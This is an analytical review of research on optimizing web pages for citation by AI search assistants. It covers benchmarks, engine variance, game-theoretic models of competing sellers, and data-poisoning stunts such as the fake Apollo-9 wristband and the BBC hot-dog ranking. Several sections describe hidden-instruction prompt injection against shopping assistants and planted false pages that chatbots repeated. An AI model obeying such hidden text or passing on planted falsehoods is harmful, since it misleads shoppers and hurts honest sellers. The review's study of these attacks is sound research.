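Retrieval score = Σ 1 ÷ (κ + rank of the field)

Here κ is a constant, and the sum runs over the four structural fields and one passage of the body text. All five have equal weight, so the structural fields can supply four of the five terms. A commercial engine may weight them quite differently.

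Kim and colleagues used these findings to develop a "stage-aware" method, which puts key names and numbers in the structural fields and the main claim at the start of the text. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, the best result in the study. They designed it after seeing what worked on this benchmark, so it needs to be tested on others.

Shopping was the only domain in which every method lowered the citation rate, which is discouraging for a dehumidifier manufacturer. The researchers suggest that product pages are already well organized for customers, and that a rewrite can lose the tone that suits a casual request for gift ideas.

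The edited pages also did worse when the researchers rephrased the queries, and worst when they made the queries more general. The rewriter tends to elaborate on what a page already contains, which ties the page more closely to its original vocabulary.

### What earns the first citation

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, tested one feature of a page at a time in 252,000 trials. They took 100 product reviews and replaced the brand names with invented ones, so that a model couldn't favour a familiar brand. They used GPT-4o to produce pairs of texts that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the review gave a price. They gave each pair to six models as the only search results and recorded which text each model cited first. For every factor except position, they presented each pair in both orders.

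They report the results as odds ratios. If a model cites the text with a price first in 80% of trials, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Above 10,000, the model almost always chose the same text, and the exact number has little meaning. These are the ratios for four of the models:

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
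| On topic or off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Listed first or second | >10,000 | >10,000 | 1,795 | >10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
| Price or no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 6.3 | 30.4 |
| Specifications or none | 8.6 | >10,000 | 15.4 | 243 |
| Evidence for claims or none | 8.0 | >10,000 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Clear sections or dense paragraphs | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

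Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, position, a recent date and a price "gatekeepers" and say each has a ratio above 100 on all six models, but in their table the ratio for price is below 40 on four of them. Even a ratio of 6.3 means the text with a price came first about 86% of the time. Layout had little effect on any model.

The date result is a problem for shoppers because the models preferred the text that looked newer, even though both texts in each pair contained the same facts. The researchers list updating timestamps among the "quick wins" for publishers, and a seller can change a timestamp without checking whether the review is still accurate. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a software company that has piloted their checklist with its own teams.

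The position result also may not hold for real pages, which differ in many ways. The two texts in that test were otherwise equivalent, so the model had little besides order to guide it. *CITECHOICE* (2026) is an audit that swaps the positions of pages retrieved by a real search service. In one example, with two pages from the US customs agency's website, moving one page from fifth place to first raised its citations from zero to one, while the other received between five and seven wherever it was placed.

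ChatGPT's behaviour also suggests that, in practice, a new date or a higher position may help a page much less than the two-text experiment implies. Jiang and colleagues calculated how well a page's position in the search results predicted whether ChatGPT cited it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position scored 0.561 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.623 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the models still cited 24.0% and 19.0%, respectively, of pages ranked below fifteenth. Publication date scored 0.482 and 0.535, neither clearly different from chance. These figures are observational, and better pages probably ranked higher, which should have made position look more important than it is.

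### Comparing methods on equal terms

Studies in this field differ in how much of a page a method may change, as well as in what they measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that one method may only add a short string to a page while another may rewrite all of it. If the second scores higher, the reason may be a better search algorithm or more freedom to edit.

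They propose a common standard that describes every edit by the part of the page it changes (such as the wording or the cited sources), the operation (such as inserting, deleting or reordering) and the cue it is meant to strengthen (such as authority or evidence). For example, moving an unchanged test result to the top of a page reorders the document's structure to make the evidence more prominent. A benchmark would list the edits it allows and what they must preserve, then give every optimizer the same pages, target model, feedback and budget.

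Besides visibility, the standard would require measuring whether the assistant still does its original task well, judged against information that doesn't come from the edited page. It would also require measuring how often the edits obey the rules. If the rules protected a warning, a rewrite that won a citation by deleting it would count as invalid.

*Humanity's Last Choice* is a proposal, and Wen and colleagues ran no experiments for it. They don't rank methods or offer evidence yet that the standard improves evaluation. They acknowledge a case for separate standards in each field, since a fixed list of permitted edits could leave out strategies nobody has thought of yet.

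For now, SAGEO Arena comes closest to a fair comparison, because it gives ten methods the same pages, rewriting model and search system. AutoGEO came last there when it edited the body text, although it had beaten the older rewrites by a wide margin in its developers' fixed-context test. AutoGEO also wrote much longer pages, so a rule about length might change the order of the methods again.

### How much live engines change by themselves

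A seller who tests an edit on a real assistant has to separate the edit's effect from the ordinary variation in the assistant's answers. *Don't Measure Once* followed 32 Swiss-German prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode for about 45 days. The researchers compared the cited sources using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two answers that cite ten sources each, five of them shared, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

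From one day to the next, the average was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. When the researchers repeated the same prompt within 24 hours, it was between 0.32 and 0.43, so most of the day-to-day variation also appeared between runs on the same day. ChatGPT was the least consistent engine within a day, at 0.23, and Gemini the most, at 0.51. For electronics and telecoms, the brands in the answers varied less than the sources. For sporting goods, where many running shoes could fit the same request, the brands varied almost as much as the sources.

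The sources change more over longer periods. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries and repeated them two months later. Only 18% of the pages in Google's AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. On questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", up to 27% of the answers also changed within five minutes.

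The same audit casts some doubt on the advice to rely on traditional SEO. On average, 53% of the websites used in an AI Overview did not appear in Google's ordinary top ten, and 27% did not appear in its top 100. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) similarly found that Overviews and ordinary results shared only about 18% of their sources, and that they differed from each other much more than two runs of either one did. Google says that both draw on its core ranking systems, but a high rank for the words the shopper typed evidently doesn't guarantee a place in the Overview.

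This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that the confidence interval around a website's share of citations is commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide on OpenAI's SearchGPT. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement to distinguish a gain of that size from noise. The paper criticizes the 2023 GEO experiment for reporting gains without such intervals.

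Suppose an edit raises the manufacturer's true citation rate from 20% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the manufacturer would need about 1,100 independent runs before the edit and 1,100 after. Seven or eight repetitions, which Martinez considers a reasonable starting point, would give only a rough idea of the rate.

More runs can't solve every problem. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that an outsider cannot undo the engine's expansion of a question into several searches. On the engines studied, the fields that appear to list retrieved pages actually list cited sources. If a page disappears from the list, the seller can't tell whether the engine failed to find it or read it and didn't cite it.

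### Whether more people visit

Visits matter more than citations to most sellers, but few studies measure visits. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, examined visits from ChatGPT to glasp.co, a website for highlighting and saving web content. Both work for the company that runs the site. In January 2026, the company changed a section containing hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos. It turned titles into questions and rewrote the opening summaries as short, self-contained answers. It also merged duplicate addresses and created missing pages that AI crawlers had requested.

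Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7-fold. Visits to the changed section grew 6.1-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold. A marketing agency could accurately report only the growth in the changed section, which would make the changes seem more effective than this comparison suggests.

To estimate the effect of the changes, the researchers took the weekly ratio *R* of visits to changed pages over visits to untouched ones, and fitted this model:

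ln *R* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃(*t* − *t*₀)*D* + error

Here *t* is the week, *t*₀ is the first week of January, and *D* is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before January, β₂ is the sudden jump in January, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The jump was about 0.60, so the ratio was e^0.60, or 1.82, times what the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54).

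Watanabe and Nakayashiki then refitted the model as if the changes had happened on various earlier dates. These false dates should have shown no effect, but they produced jumps averaging 0.24, and the largest in either direction was 0.65. The test gave a p-value of 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they call their result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The untouched pages are also a doubtful baseline. Their visits from ChatGPT fell by about two-thirds between July and December 2025, while visits to the other section fell by only a third. If the two groups were already responding so differently to changes at ChatGPT, dividing one group's visits by the other's does not fully remove the platform's influence.

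ChatGPT also changed during the study. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight*, it began showing more prominent links to brands on 7 May 2026, and visits from ChatGPT to websites jumped. The change may have inflated the growth figures for May. It is less likely to explain the estimated jump in January, which stayed at 1.83 when the researchers excluded an unusual spike in early May.

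Google visits to the changed pages fell by about 25%, close to the 20% fall across the site. This is somewhat reassuring after the retrieval losses in SAGEO Arena, but the company did not rewrite pages that already received a meaningful number of visits from Google, so it did not test the effect on those pages.

Martinez found one other traffic result from a live service. Pinterest reported 20% more traffic than a control group after a large GEO project. The report doesn't describe the group sizes, the assignment method or the changes Pinterest made in enough detail for another seller to know what to expect.

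## What happens when every seller optimizes

A seller that gains from an edit can expect its rivals to make the same edit. Suppose five dehumidifier pages each supply 20% of an answer, and a rewrite makes a model use a page 1.5 times as heavily. If one manufacturer rewrites its page, its share rises to 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or 27.3%, and the other four fall to 18.2% each. If all five rewrite, each is back at 20% and has paid for the work. No manufacturer can safely return to its old page, because an unedited page among four rewritten ones would supply only 1 ÷ 7, or 14.3%.

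Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five sources at once and found that the edits didn't help every page equally. But the pages' shares of visibility still add up to a fixed total, which is why Martinez calls this kind of visibility redistributive.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, put the same point into an equation. Publisher *i* receives

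*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − λᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is publisher *i*'s share of the citations, *d*ᵢ is how far it has moved its page from the original, and λᵢ is how much each unit of that change reduces its payoff. The shares add up to 1, so the publishers' payoffs add up to 1 − Σ λᵢ*d*ᵢ, and editing can only lower that total. Dekel and colleagues count the benefit to users separately, so editing could still be worthwhile if it improves the answers.

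### Several attackers at once

When every seller optimizes, the total number of recommendations can fall, leaving them all worse off. Nestaas and colleagues, who had used hidden instructions to make Bing favour an unknown camera, also tested what happens when several sellers use them. They asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend a product from four competing fictitious listings, and varied how many contained hidden instructions. A seller did better by using them, however many rivals did. But when all four used them, the assistants recommended every product less often than when none did.

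The damage varied between models. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it found several attacks. In the tests with fictitious books, when a model recommended only one book, that book almost always had hidden instructions, so sellers who wanted to be the only recommendation had a strong reason to attack. The pattern was similar when the fictitious products competed with real cameras and books.

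The same pattern also appeared when models chose between news plugins. By default, Claude 3 Opus picked a neutral plugin that gathered news from several organizations. A single news provider could override that choice by attacking, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or picked none. GPT-4 Turbo rarely picked the neutral plugin. With that model, attacking always benefited a provider, although the model picked attackers less often overall when there were several.

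Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off when everyone attacks than when nobody does. A pure zero-sum contest can't have that outcome because its total is fixed, so whatever one seller loses, another gains. Recommendation rates have no fixed total because an assistant can recommend all four cameras or none. The five dehumidifier pages compete for shares of the answer, which is a zero-sum contest, but the cost of rewriting turns it into a mild prisoner's dilemma.

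These tests left out retrieval, and Martinez points out that they don't show where competition on the open web would settle. Leading models now ignore most hidden instructions, so a similar dilemma today would have to come mainly from ordinary-looking text.

### Rewriting at rising adoption rates

In C-SEO Bench, Puerto and colleagues tested ordinary rewriting while varying the share of competing sellers who optimize their text. They took the two methods that had worked best for a single seller and increased the number of adopters from one to ten, using GPT-4o-mini on Amazon goods and video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when every seller had adopted the method. Puerto and colleagues describe the contest as congested and zero-sum, in contrast to the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found.

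That contrast comes partly from how the test measures gains. If ten products are ranked, their average place is always 5.5, so they can't all rise or fall together. An average gain of about zero is therefore almost guaranteed when every seller optimizes. The more informative result is that the gain shrinks gradually as more sellers optimize.

The average gain also doesn't show whether a seller should adopt the method. With Amazon goods, a lone adopter of the best method gained 0.36 places, so its nine rivals lost an average of 0.04 each. Suppose the reverse holds when nine sellers have adopted it, so that each is 0.04 places ahead of where it started and the tenth is 0.36 behind. The nine have gained almost nothing, but the tenth would still gain 0.36 places by adopting the method, as much as the first seller did.

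Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, ran a larger test at the bank Capital One. Using the GEO-bench queries, they rewrote from none to all four of the target page's rivals. They call the last case 80% adoption, although every rival has optimized. The rewrites used a mixture of methods: a random combination of edits, added quotations, or AutoGEO's rules. The table shows the target page's average PAWC for two models, first with no rivals rewritten and then averaged over the five adoption rates.

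| Edit to the target page | gpt-oss-120b, no rivals | gpt-oss-120b, all rates | Llama 3.3 70B, no rivals | Llama 3.3 70B, all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.03 | 17.99 | 20.18 | 19.16 |
| Quotations added | 21.96 | 19.60 | 22.59 | 21.55 |
| Statistics added | 23.08 | 21.65 | 22.38 | 21.27 |
| AutoGEO | 27.16 | 24.75 | 23.85 | 21.99 |
| AgenticGEO | 27.95 | 25.20 | 26.80 | 23.61 |
| Competitor-aware method | 32.62 | 29.93 | 29.55 | 25.87 |

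At 80% adoption, with gpt-oss-120b writing the answers, pages that used a single strategy, such as adding quotations, scored lower than an unedited page had before anyone optimized. But leaving the page alone would usually have been worse still. Averaged over the adoption rates, all 15 single edits in the study scored higher than no edit with this model.

### Choosing an edit by reading the rivals

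The method in the last row of the table, which the researchers developed, chooses edits after looking at the competing pages. It starts from a menu of 15 edits, such as adding statistics, shortening the text or listing pros and cons. Each can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. To train the system, Sourirajan and colleagues went through four steps:

1. For each training query, a search program tests up to 50 combinations. After each test, it updates a formula that estimates the effect of every edit and every pair of edits, and uses the formula to choose what to try next.
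2. The program keeps the best combination, provided that it clearly beats an unedited page. It pairs this with a very similar combination that did clearly worse.
3. A larger language model writes a justification for each of the two, based on the documents.
4. A small model learns from these pairs to prefer the better choice and the reasoning behind it.

Once trained, the small model reads the query and all five pages, then recommends a combination of edits. The input doesn't include how many rivals have optimized, so the model has to infer this from signs such as newly added statistics. It tends to choose edits that the others have used less. Without the written reasoning, it scored about 24, compared with 32.62 with it.

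Sourirajan and colleagues report that their method's score fell 11.4% as adoption rose from zero to 80%, the smallest drop of the methods compared. The method clearly scores highest, but the averages in the table only partly support the claim that it withstands competition better. On gpt-oss-120b, its average was 8% below its score without competition. The drop was 10% for AgenticGEO, but only 4% for a simple edit that made the tone more authoritative. With Llama, the method's lead over AgenticGEO shrank from 2.75 points to 2.26.

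The new method doesn't solve the underlying problem either. None of the simulated rivals used it. If all five sellers did, their shares would still average 20%, and each would have paid for a system that reads the other four sellers' pages. The advantage also depends on rivals leaving their pages unchanged after the system has read them, but real rivals could read the new page and respond.

Whether such a contest settles depends partly on how the assistant gives out citations. Dekel and colleagues analysed sellers who keep making any change that improves their own payoff. They prove that some contests have no stable outcome when the whole reward goes to the page closest to the answer, so at least one seller always has a reason to edit again. The answer also changes as sellers edit, because it is partly an average of their pages. In the paper's simulations, contests usually settled under a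 rule that spreads credit more smoothly, but a stable contest wasn't necessarily better for publishers or users.

### When restraint can pay

Sellers who meet repeatedly may have a reason to hold back. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers of interchangeable products who decide in each period whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. A successful lone attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its normal value, because the answers have become less useful. Otherwise, they split the normal market evenly. With the market's value set at 1, the four possible payoffs are:

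- *R* = ½, when both hold back
- *T* = ½ + *p*/2 − *c*, for attacking a rival who holds back
- *S* = (1 − *p*)/2, for holding back while the rival attacks
- *P* = ½ − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c*, when both attack

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Suppose two dehumidifier makers share a market worth $100,000 a month in profit, and take the invented values *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.05 and β = 0.6. The first manufacturer's monthly profit is then:

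| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer holds back | *R* = $50,000 | *S* = $25,000 |
| Manufacturer attacks | *T* = $70,000 | *P* = $40,000 |

In a single month, attacking earns more whatever the rival does. Over many months, the rival can retaliate. Hu first considers a harsh policy known as "grim trigger", in which both sellers hold back until one attacks, and then both attack forever. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next month. Holding back forever is worth *R* ÷ (1 − δ), while attacking now is worth *T* + δ*P* ÷ (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

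δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*) = (70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.67

With a δ of 0.9, restraint is worth $500,000 and attacking is worth $430,000. With a δ of 0.5, restraint is worth $100,000 and attacking is worth $110,000, so an impatient seller attacks. If the rival retaliates only once and then forgives, a seller must be more patient for restraint to be the better choice. The condition becomes δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*), which is 0.8 in this example.

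### Why a weaker attack can be more tempting

It seems obvious that a defence which makes attacks fail more often would encourage restraint. In Hu's model, it can do the opposite. Suppose a defence halves the success rate in the example from 50% to 25%. The result depends on what happens to the cost of an attack:

| | Gain from attacking first (*T* − *R*) | Loss once both attack (*R* − *P*) | δ needed for restraint |
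|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.67 |
| Success halved, cost unchanged | $7,500 | $6,250 | 0.55 |
| Success and cost both halved | $10,000 | $3,750 | 0.73 |

The defence works if the cost of an attack stays the same. But a seller may spend less on a weaker attack. In that case, the temptation to attack falls by half, but the punishment for attacking falls by more, because two weak attacks rarely both succeed and spoil the market. A seller with a δ of 0.7 would hold back without the defence but attack with it.

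Hu also finds "futile defense regions", where capping the success rate of attacks has no effect. This can happen when sellers choose how strong an attack to build, because the most profitable attack may already fall below the cap. In the example, with costs proportional to success and a δ of 0.7, the most profitable attack works about 18% of the time, so capping success at 25% would change nothing. Raising the cost of attacks is more dependable because it always lowers the δ needed for restraint.

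These are predictions from a model, and nobody has tested them on sellers. Hu estimates from published experiments that an attack could plausibly cost anywhere from 0.015% to 45% of a period's profit. With the example's other values, the required δ is 0.83 at the low end, and nobody would attack at the high end. The low end seems more realistic for persuasive text, since CORE's arguments cost only a few cents per product. Hu's β is harder to estimate, because the experiment by Nestaas and colleagues suggests only that it is below 1.

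### Many sellers, hidden moves and easy entry

Real markets often have far more than two sellers. If ten sellers each normally earn $10,000 a month, a lone attacker with the same 50% success rate and $5,000 cost can expect $50,000. If all ten attack, each earns about $5,000, since all ten attacks will almost never succeed at once. The δ needed for restraint rises from 0.67 to (50 − 10) ÷ (50 − 5), or 0.89, because a small seller has much more to gain from an attack and much less to lose afterwards.

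Hu reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that restraint becomes easier when there are already many attackers and more join them. But his formulas for many sellers give every attacker a winner's share, even those whose attacks failed, and the formulas don't reduce to his own two-seller payoffs when there are only two sellers. The conclusion therefore needs to be rederived.

The model also assumes that at the end of every period, each seller sees what the other did. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and that these noisy signals would make restraint harder to maintain. A manufacturer whose citations fall can't easily tell whether a rival attacked, the search system changed or the answers varied from run to run. If it retaliates by mistake, it may start the contest it wanted to avoid.

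Delay also weakens the threat. A period in the model is effectively the time rivals take to notice an attack and respond. If a dollar next month is worth 95 cents today, a dollar in a year is worth 0.95¹² dollars, or about 54 cents. Under grim trigger, the two manufacturers in the example would hold back if they could detect attacks within a month, but not if detection took a year.

New sellers also make restraint harder to sustain, because retaliation works by threatening future profits and a newcomer has few to lose. A newcomer could also attack under one brand name and return under another. Hu leaves entry out of the model, but his analysis of unequal sellers suggests a similar problem. Restraint holds only if the most tempted seller accepts it, likely the one with the cheapest attack, the highest success rate or the least patience. Two large brands that watch each other closely might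 sustain restraint, but sellers in a marketplace category with hundreds of similar dehumidifiers probably could not.

### What users lose

A seller's loss is not necessarily a shopper's loss. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, separate the two with a short calculation. If a share α of an answer moves from a source of relevance *r*⁻ to one of relevance *r*⁺, the second source gains α and the first loses it. The change for the user is

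α(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

The user loses nothing if a fifth of the answer shifts from one page to an equally useful one, and benefits if it shifts to a more relevant one. If it shifts from a page rated 3 for relevance to one rated 2, the answer's relevance falls by 0.2.

Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated market of 100 websites. Each site submitted a short profile of what it offered, and a user's agent chose which sites to query before seeing any of their documents. The researchers replayed 9,771 real search requests in order and let ten of the sites rewrite their profiles after each day. Those ten could see their own results, but not their rivals' profiles or the rule for choosing sites.

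Over 60 days, the ten sites gained 48.6% more exposure. The quality of the agent's choices fell by 1.25 points, from 51.91 to 50.66 on a 100-point scale, and the quality of the documents in the answers fell by 0.47. In two repeat runs, the quality of the choices fell by 0.40 and 1.15 points. These losses are small, partly because only ten sites were competing this way, but they show no sign of reversing, and the profiles had almost stopped changing by the last 20 days.

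The harm occurred mostly in requests where none of the ten sites had anything relevant. In one case, Academia.edu added claims about research topics to its profile. The agent then chose it for a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, even though its documents had repeatedly gone unused for similar requests. When one of the sites did have something relevant, its better answers roughly made up for what the other sites lost.

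Competition can also change the content of the pages. In the study by Sourirajan and colleagues, the competitor-aware method raised the score for covering key points from 6.60 to 7.48, while the score for faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 4.90. The faithfulness score measures how far the result departs from the original source, so an addition can lower it whether it is a useful new fact or an invention. The instructions to the rewriter forbade made-up quotations, sources and numbers, but the researchers did not check whether the additions were true.

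The experiment with several attackers shows the clearest loss to users. A shopper who asks Claude for a camera and gets no recommendation has to start the search again. That may still be better than a confident recommendation based on hidden instructions, but an honest seller among the four listings also loses the sale.

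## Fake products and self-ranked lists that chatbots repeated

When rival sellers all tune their pages for the same question, their gains largely cancel out. A seller can avoid much of that competition by planting text about something no other page describes, such as a new brand or an invented ranking. In early 2026, China's state broadcaster and a BBC reporter each tried this with entirely false claims, and popular chatbots repeated them.

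### The Apollo-9 wristband

China Central Television (CCTV) airs a consumer-rights show every 15 March. For the 2026 show, an industry insider bought a program named Liqing GEO on a shopping site and used it to promote the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist. Its supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and a blood-sugar monitor. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened:

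1. The insider entered the invented details. The software wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, complete with fake user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.
2. The software logged in to accounts that somebody had set up in advance on publishing platforms, and posted two of the articles.
3. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name, and it quoted the false claims.
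4. Over the next three days, he posted 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and testimonials.
5. He then asked major models to recommend smart health bracelets, without naming the Apollo-9. Two of them listed it, in prominent positions.

Other reports condense these events. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) says that two models recommended the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles going online. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, says that one chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so three days later. The accounts are mostly consistent if "within hours" refers to the question that named the product. In that case, two articles were online when the first model repeated the claims, and 13 were online when two models recommended the wristband in answer to a general question.

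None of these reports names the models. According to Cheng, ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's core reasoning. Alibaba's statement does not settle whether Qwen repeated false information, because a model can reason well and still repeat a false page that its search found.

The general question was the harder test because a model could have answered it with a real wristband. But the reports don't include how many models the insider tried or how often he asked each one, so two successes are little evidence of how reliably the method works.

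Repeating the test today would not show whether chatbots have become better at recognizing planted articles, because a search for the Apollo-9 now also leads to news reports about the hoax. A chatbot that calls the wristband fake may only be repeating those reports. Something similar happened with "bixonimania", an eye condition that a researcher invented and described in fake papers. Chatbots presented it as real, although the papers included the words "this entire paper is made up". NDTV reports that the chatbots began to change their answers after she wrote about the experiment.

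### The BBC's hot-dog test

Thomas Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, which the BBC published in February 2026, describes a simpler test with a single article. Germain, a technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The other reporters on the list were either invented or real people who had given permission.

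Less than 24 hours later, Germain asked chatbots about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers included a note that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious.

He also published an invented list of traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched Google for them and got an AI Overview describing two of the officers and their achievements.

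Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried the same trick with an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had more support by then because the BBC and several blogs had written about it, although the BBC had written that it was false. If he is right, an article that exposes a false claim can also make an assistant more likely to repeat it, by adding another page that links the name to the subject.

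### Questions that few pages answer

Both stunts exploited a "data void", researchers' term for a subject with little or no reliable content. The assistant's search still returns something, and the page that most closely matches the question goes into the model's context with nothing to contradict it. The model can't check the page against its training data either, because the name is new. On an ordinary results page, a user might notice that the only source for the champion is the champion's own website, but a written answer can hide how thin the evidence is.

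Closely matching the question also matters for ordinary commercial queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, most of them about home internet service in the United States. They compared pages on the same website to keep the site's reputation from distorting the result. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations. Common additions such as FAQ blocks and summary boxes had no significant effect in this comparison.

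In the crowded home internet market, a page's own properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. Whether ChatGPT's search had retrieved the page explained 32%. Many pages can match a question about home internet, so a good match doesn't guarantee a citation. Germain's article, by contrast, had almost no competition for a question nearly identical to its title.

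A planted page also has to compete with brands that the model already has information about. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page. In a second market, made up of small vendors of business software, the models had little prior information about the brands, and a vendor held a stable position only when the search found evidence about it. Planted text is therefore likely to have more influence when the products are obscure than when the answers include a household name.

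*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots repeat or link to a single planted page. The researchers set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established websites and on new sites that the researchers had submitted for indexing. For pages on new sites left for search engines to discover, it was about 8%, assuming the three groups were about equal in size.

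The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, so roughly 22% of all answers passed it on without one. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. No large difference appeared between the three models, although the sample could have missed a small one.

The 31% counts every appearance of the page, including answers that expressed doubt about it. It also applies only if the user already knows the planted term. A shopper won't ask about the Apollo-9 without having heard of it, so a seller who fills a data void still needs an advertisement or a forum post to make people curious about the name. That limit applies less to a question such as "best dehumidifier for a damp crawl space in a cold climate", which a shopper might ask unprompted and few pages might answer.

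### A made-up concept and contested questions

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, compared a subject that had little or no existing coverage to more contested ones. They wrote articles about a made-up technical concept, a made-up product and a debate about technology. They posted one article on each subject to each of nine publishing platforms, 27 in all, and chose the platforms because assistants often cite them. They then asked ten assistants about all three subjects for a week. The articles contained invented phrases and numbers so that the researchers could recognize the material in an answer even if it cited no sources.

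| Subject | Assistants that cited an article within a week | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns make the method look more effective than it was, because they leave out assistants that never cited an article and, for the rest, the days before their first citation. Across all assistants, subjects and days, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

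The made-up product did much worse than the made-up concept, although both were equally new to the web. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Only the planted articles could define the concept, but pages about real products can help answer whether the made-up product suited a purpose, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. For the same reason, the Apollo-9's appearance in a general list of wristbands is more surprising than the first model's repetition of its features.

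The main test had only one subject of each kind, and Liu and colleagues caution that the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together. A follow-up tested ten more invented subjects, including products, foods and places, with three posts for each. For nine of the ten, at least one assistant cited a post or repeated a detail from one. The number of assistants that cited the posts ranged from zero to eight depending on the subject, so even inventing a subject doesn't guarantee citations.

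The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, an article on a platform that assistants often cited appeared in an answer before its counterpart on a rarely cited platform. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to produce any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations in a week. Germain's success with a personal website therefore looks unusual. His site may already have been visible in search engines, which would fit the test by Guerra and colleagues, where visibility was important.

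More posts on a frequently cited platform helped, with diminishing returns. The subject with one article on Sohu, a Chinese portal, received 24 citations across the ten assistants, and the subject with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each level had only one subject, so some of the increase may be due to differences between the subjects.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the made-up concept on each of those four days, possibly because the search system still had saved copies.

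### Self-ranked lists

Germain's article imitated the self-ranked list, a common marketing format in which a publisher puts its own product first in a "best of" article. Tests by Caville, Kayser and colleagues suggested that this format suits assistants well. The title often repeats the shopper's question, and the text ranks the products and gives reasons.

An assistant may repeat a self-ranked list without mentioning that its author sells the top-ranked product, whereas someone reading the list on the manufacturer's website can see who wrote it. The ranking can still be accurate. The dehumidifier manufacturer, for example, may sincerely consider its machine the quietest and describe nine rivals fairly.

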